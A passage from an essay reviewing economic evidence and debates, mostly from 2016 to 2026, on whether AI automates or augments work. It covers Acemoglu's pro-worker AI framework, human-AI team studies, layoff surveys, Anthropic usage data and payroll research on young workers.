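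Lower costs can also bring back some of the lost work, as they did for bank tellers, but they do so on a large scale only if the machine is much cheaper or better than the worker. Acemoglu warns that there can be very little gain if the machine is only a marginal improvement or is expensive to fit into the business (reported in Fortune, 2026).

To illustrate the difference, suppose a firm has 100 workers, pays each $50,000 a year and has no other costs. Machines take over a fifth of the work, so 80 people can produce the original output. The firm passes all the savings on to customers, who buy 1.5 percent more for each 1 percent off the price.

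If the machines needed for the original output cost $900,000 a year, the firm saves only $100,000 of the $1 million it paid for that work. The price falls by 2 percent, sales rise by 3 percent and the firm employs about 82 people. To return to its old size, it would need new tasks for 18 more. If the machines cost $100,000, the price falls by 18 percent, sales rise by 27 percent and the firm employs about 102. Mediocre automation is therefore worse for these workers than brilliant automation. Even in the better case, wages make up a slightly smaller share of the firm's costs than before.

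Acemoglu defended this account in a podcast interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). He said that studies of firms and industries clearly show automation reducing labor's share of income, though not necessarily wages. Cowen objected that automation had made countries rich, that labor's share of US income had fallen only from 62 to 60 percent after adjusting for pay in company shares, and that a new study of France found no harm to labor's share. Acemoglu replied that long-run wage growth came from automation together with new tasks, so it is not evidence of what automation does by itself. He also argued that the mix of automation and new tasks is partly a choice. Japanese, South Korean and some German carmakers redesigned jobs around their robots and created many new tasks, which American companies did not do.

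The record is less clear for the economy as a whole than for particular industries. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report that labor's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. They also report that labor's share of national income fell from 58 to 52 percent, which is a larger drop than Cowen's figure but much smaller than the one in manufacturing.

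### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson, also an MIT economist, call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They divide technologies into five kinds and illustrate most of them with examples from an electrician's work.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
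| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Unclear |
| Automation | A robot that installs cable | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | A blood oximeter that lets a technician do a test that once took several specialists | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Unclear |
| New task-creating | Fiber-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Up | Yes |

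"Labor-augmenting" is narrower here than Davenport and Kirby's "augmentation." It covers only tools that make people more effective at tasks they already do, and such tools may not raise their pay. Suppose an installer completes ten jobs a week at $100 each, and a better tool raises that to fifteen. If competition pushes the price down to $60, the installer's weekly revenue falls from $1,000 to $900. Davenport and Kirby tended to assume that people would be better off if machines made them more capable, but Acemoglu and his co-authors keep Autor's condition that the skill must also be scarce. School crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, mainly because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

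New tasks pass this test because they create demand for expertise that few people yet have. Data science, for example, hardly existed as an occupation before companies began collecting huge amounts of data, but by 2024 it employed 246,000 Americans at a median salary of $113,000.

But new jobs don't always require much expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and the pay was low because many people could do them. New work also doesn't necessarily go to the people who lost the old work. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required a college education.

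Gans thought the definition contradicted itself, because a technology that gives more people a skill also makes that skill less scarce. Universal schooling reduced the advantage of those who could already read, yet nobody calls schooling bad for workers. This counts against using "pro-worker" as a general measure of what is good. Acemoglu and his co-authors say that a technology can fail their test and still benefit society, but the name makes that easy to forget.

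### Market failures and remedies

Acemoglu and his co-authors give several reasons why a firm might not buy a pro-worker tool even if it would help the firm produce more. Workers with rare knowledge can often get paid more than they could earn elsewhere, so a manager can raise the shareholders' portion by making those workers easier to replace. Managers may even choose a technology that lowers total output if the owners' gain is larger than the loss. If a company is in conflict with a union, its managers may automate to depend less on union members.

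Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. Large AI companies have built their business around selling it, and start-ups make what those companies will buy. Many researchers also see artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, as the field's highest goal. People who expect AGI within a few years have little reason to build tools that help workers such as electricians in the meantime.

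Acemoglu and his co-authors consider AGI distant. They argue that AI is better suited to collaboration than to automation because an automatic system must be almost flawless, while a tool for an expert can be useful even if it sometimes makes mistakes. That argument gets weaker as AI agents become more reliable. Their evidence of underinvestment is also thin. They write that no authoritative estimates exist, and they rely on anecdotes and their own reading of where the money goes. In the abstract of the working-paper version, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, they say only that market failures "may lead to underinvestment".

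They offer nine policies, most of which change incentives without requiring anyone to approve particular products:

- Governments could use their spending on health care and education to buy tools that support nurses and teachers. Public insurance programs pay for 43 percent of US health care, so government is already a very large customer.
- Congress could tax hiring and training on the same terms as investment in equipment and software.
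- New laws could give workers some ownership of their expertise when companies train AI on it. This addresses Ford's fear that employees' records will teach the software that replaces them.
- Antitrust authorities could make room for companies with other business models, and states could relax licensing rules that stop nurses or paralegals from taking on more advanced work.

The remaining proposals are AI expertise within government, research grants, prize competitions and a stronger voice for workers.

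Davenport and Kirby directed most of their advice to workers and managers, but in their 2016 book they also asked governments to favor jobs that complement machines. This goes further than their preference for public jobs over a basic income. The MIT economists want policy to influence which machines companies build. A worker who steps aside or steps in, as Davenport and Kirby advised, is still adapting to technology that somebody else designed.

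Acemoglu (2026) argued in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, a July article for *The Atlantic*, that forty years of digital technology had increased inequality and polarized the labor market. He wrote that AI could avoid the same result, but only if society redirected it from excessive automation toward pro-worker uses.

### Can anyone steer a technology?

In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that steering AI toward complementing people is close to impossible. The statement, which Acemoglu signed, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to attempt it. Smith replied that inventors cannot know whether a technology will complement workers or replace them. In 1765, James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted the end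 of human radiologists, but their hiring and pay then boomed. Smith also expected that a panel of experts would do the steering, and would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random. He saw no wave of job losses in US employment rates that would justify the attempt, although Brynjolfsson's study of payroll records points to trouble for young workers in some occupations.

*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post for the American Enterprise Institute, adds that planning around today's jobs could leave less room for kinds of work nobody has imagined yet.

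Acemoglu addressed the point about experts in his interview with Cowen, though not in reply to Smith. He said he had never wanted a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker and permit only that kind. He thought change had to begin with the aspirations of entrepreneurs and technology companies, with public policy in "a supporting role". In October he put more weight on government. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, reprints his statement that if a technology will shape a democratic society's future, democratic institutions should decide its direction.

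Under either answer, well-meaning developers would still have to guess how employers will use their tools, and the MIT economists' own examples show how hard that is. One is an assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work. The economists guess that it differs little, technically, from the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, and they cannot say whether employers will use the assistant in the same way.

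Equal taxes on labor and capital avoid much of this difficulty. Brynjolfsson notes that broad incentives for hiring and training let companies find out by trial and error which uses of a technology complement people, so no official has to classify the technology in advance. Purchases for schools and hospitals do require such judgments, but a hospital can try a tool with its own nurses and stop paying for it if it fails.

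## What has happened to jobs and to human–machine teams since 2016?

In a *Financial Times* review of *Only Humans Need Apply* in May 2016, Andrew Hill described the book as a fine call to action but wondered whether its hopes for employers were wishful thinking. Davenport and Kirby expected companies to treat keeping people employable as part of their "social licence to operate". Hill thought bosses would be strongly tempted to choose the most efficient machine instead. He proposed a sequel in 2026, when readers would know whether people who had taken the book's advice still had fulfilling work or had been "merely treading water ahead of a tsunami".

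There is now a good deal of evidence, most of it from the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Teams of people and machines

Davenport and Kirby had relied on freestyle chess for their claim that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested the claim by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and her co-authors converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g. Apart from a correction for small samples, it is

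g = (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ is the average score of the people working with AI, M₂ is the average score they are compared with, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

The results behind this average vary widely by task. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. Across all the experiments, combining the two brought a gain of 0.46 where people were stronger and a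 loss of 0.54 where the AI was stronger. This is awkward for Davenport and Kirby, because as machines improve, there are more tasks where adding a human partner lowers the score.

Newer experiments show much the same pattern. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and they came from a different set of experiments, so the bigger shortfall does not prove that teamwork is getting worse. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, most of the models in them are probably weaker than those of late 2026.

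One problem is that people defer to machines when they shouldn't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgment, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

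However, in most of the experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors pooled in 2024, the person and the AI each answered the whole question and the person made the final decision. Davenport and Kirby usually wanted the machine to do the tasks it was good at and the person to do the rest instead. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work this way did better than other teams, although the comparison cannot show that the division was the cause. The disappointing averages are therefore evidence mainly against having a person check a stronger machine's answers.

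Employers may also need a person for reasons unrelated to performance. Ping An Good Doctor, a Chinese medical service, uses AI to suggest diagnoses, but a diagnosis is valid only if a physician issues it. That rule protects physicians' work even if the software becomes better at diagnosis than they are.

### What employers chose

For several years, Davenport saw little reason to change his mind about employers. In *The AI Advantage* (2018), he expected augmentation to matter more than large-scale automation. One of his reasons, quoted in the blog post *Thomas Davenport on the potential impact of augmentation*, was that most managers "neither want nor expect" such automation.

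In 2022 he and Steven Miller of Singapore Management University published *Working with AI*, a book of 29 case studies. Eastwood's *New book explores how AI really changes the way we work* quotes Davenport's conclusion that augmentation "doesn't appear to result in job loss". But the cases were examples of people working with AI, so they could not show much about workplaces where people no longer did the work. The conclusion was also hard to disprove because Miller defined automation as a machine taking over enough tasks to displace the person, and augmentation as a machine taking over smaller tasks while the person stayed involved.

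Managers no longer say what they said in 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports a survey by the consulting firm Mercer in which 99 percent of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years. Only 32 percent of executives thought their organizations were good at combining people with AI. "At least somewhat" could mean very few jobs, but chief executives who expect such cuts have not ruled out replacing people.

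Many employers have cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, described a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives. Only 2 percent of organizations had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. According to *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article about the survey, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, 39 percent had made low to moderate ones, and 29 percent were hiring fewer people than usual. In a later report, summarized in HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, Davenport and Srinivasan advised employers not to base such decisions on unproven potential.

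The cuts do not seem to have raised returns so far. Angelo (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the research firm Gartner had surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. About 80 percent of the companies had reduced their workforce, but those reductions did not correlate with a higher return on investment. That fits Davenport and Kirby's argument that cutting wages brings no lasting advantage. It also undermines their prediction, because employers made the cuts anyway.

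### Automating and augmenting uses

Unlike surveys of executives, records of AI use show how people actually divide work with a machine. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes such records in its Economic Index. Software sorts conversations by how the user and Claude work together. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little or no further input, or mainly sends back corrections. Augmentation covers more collaborative exchanges, such as working through a problem together or asking Claude to explain something.

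The boundary between automation and augmentation is debatable. Someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual is automating by this definition, but Davenport and Kirby might well have called it augmentation.

In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77 percent of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of use in the Claude app. Companies use that interface to build Claude into their own software, so often no person is involved. By February 2026, augmentation made up 53 percent of conversations in the app, up from 52 percent three months earlier, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Automation through the programming interface fell sharply over the same period. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic also noted a slight rise in augmentation there.

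These shares are less informative about work than they used to be, because people now give Claude long tasks to carry out by itself. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided on its own, from 1 for none to 5 for extreme. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool built for such tasks, than in ordinary chat and Cowork, a similar tool for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the same kind of task. A typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

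Researchers have to look at payrolls to find out what has happened to employment, because even a perfect classification of conversations would not measure the number of jobs. An employee may automate ten tasks and keep her job, while eight lawyers who collaborate closely with software may do the work of ten. About 35 percent of weekday conversations in chat and Cowork are personal and have no direct bearing on anyone's job.

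### Young workers and everyone else

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers had stayed stable.

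The August 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson and colleagues follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far language models could do their tasks, then divided them into five groups. From November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If employment in exposed work had kept pace, it would have reached 110 percent of its starting level instead of 89 percent. The shortfall is

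1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

or 19 percent. A year earlier the same measure gave 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4 percent, against 6 percent for the whole sample.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers already in exposed jobs were no more likely to leave than before. Davenport and Kirby had expected machines to gradually displace workers from their jobs, but these employers mostly hired fewer newcomers instead.

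Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used Anthropic's categories to test whether employment varies with how people use AI. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automating use. Augmenting use had no clear relationship with their employment, but for workers aged 41 to 49, each standard deviation increase in augmenting use was associated with about 2 percentage points more growth. This comes closer than any other employment evidence to supporting Davenport and Kirby's distinction, but the benefit is small and goes to experienced workers.

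None of this proves that AI caused the decline. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. That could mean that graduates' jobs suffered for some other reason, or that AI is good at what colleges teach. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT appeared, though the decline has since gone well beyond reversing that boom.

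Other data show a weaker effect or a different cause. In a large government survey, the gap for young workers between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 percentage points and could have been due to chance, compared with 13 points in the ADP records for the same period. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to reproduce this result with payroll data but still found a link with AI. Like Gimbel and colleagues and Eckhardt and Goldschlag, whom they cite, they found no widespread job losses in exposed occupations.

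Layoff counts also suggest a modest effect. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. HRD America reported in December that US unemployment was only 4.0 percent in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month.

The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, so it misses most of what the payroll researchers found. It may also include cuts that companies blame on AI but would have made anyway. The reasons employers give change quickly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centers employed 319,000 more people than it would have on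 its normal trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off marketing staff are likely to get them.

Low unemployment may not last either. In October, Goldman forecast that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank also found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. If they do again, figures from a year without a recession will understate the layoffs employers have planned. Experience may also protect people less once they lose a job. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that displaced people take about five weeks longer to find new work, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most.

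### The five steps in 2026

Stepping forward, which means building the machines, looked like one of the safer choices in 2015, when Bill Gates called programming "safe for now". AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Goldman reports that unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for all technology workers. Someone still has to decide what to build and whether it works, so experienced engineers have more to offer than the advice of 2015 might suggest, while beginners have less.

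Those decisions belong to what Davenport and Kirby called stepping up, and many people who use AI doubt that it will ever have the judgment to make them. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, respondents often named judgment, knowledge of the situation and building trust when asked what AI would never manage. People with at least 15 years of experience thought AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than people in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points. The respondents used Claude regularly, and many worked in computing or management, so the figures do not describe workers in general.

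Most people learn that kind of judgment in junior jobs, which employers in exposed occupations are filling less often. More than a third of the people in the survey thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60 percent chance of losing their job within a year.

The value of stepping in, or overseeing the machine's decisions, depends on what the overseer knows. Anyone who knew of Ben Bernanke's book contract could have corrected the mortgage software's decision. An overseer who has only the information already given to a more accurate machine may make its decisions worse, as happened with the hotel reviews.

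Taste and skill with people, two strengths of workers who "step aside," do not protect a job by themselves. Goldman sees AI holding back employment in graphic design and customer service. A senior lawyer whose clients trust her personally is in a better position than a call-center agent who never speaks to the same customer twice.

Stepping narrowly protects people less now that AI can write software cheaply and one general-purpose model can serve many small trades. A specialist like Gary Joyal, the franchise broker, is safest if his knowledge of the owners has never been written down.

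### Davenport and Kirby since the book

Davenport has become more cautious. In *AI, Jobs, and Uncertainty*, a 2026 interview with Babson Thought & Action, he said the book's argument that augmentation was the most likely and the smartest course "was right for about a decade." In his view, earlier AI replaced few jobs because it mostly helped people make better decisions, such as what price to charge. Generative AI, by contrast, produces content, and agents carry out tasks.

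He thought some job losses were likely but did not predict mass unemployment. He said that most forecasts of job losses had been far too pessimistic and that companies are slow to change. He asked where firms would find experienced workers later if they hired no beginners now. He also called for regulation and government help for people who lose their jobs.

Kirby does not appear to have published a similar reassessment. Her latest signed statement on the subject seems to be *The Human Imperative*, which she and Straub wrote in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. She was still involved with the Global Peter Drucker Forum, a management conference, in 2024, but there is no public record of whether she shares Davenport's change of mind.
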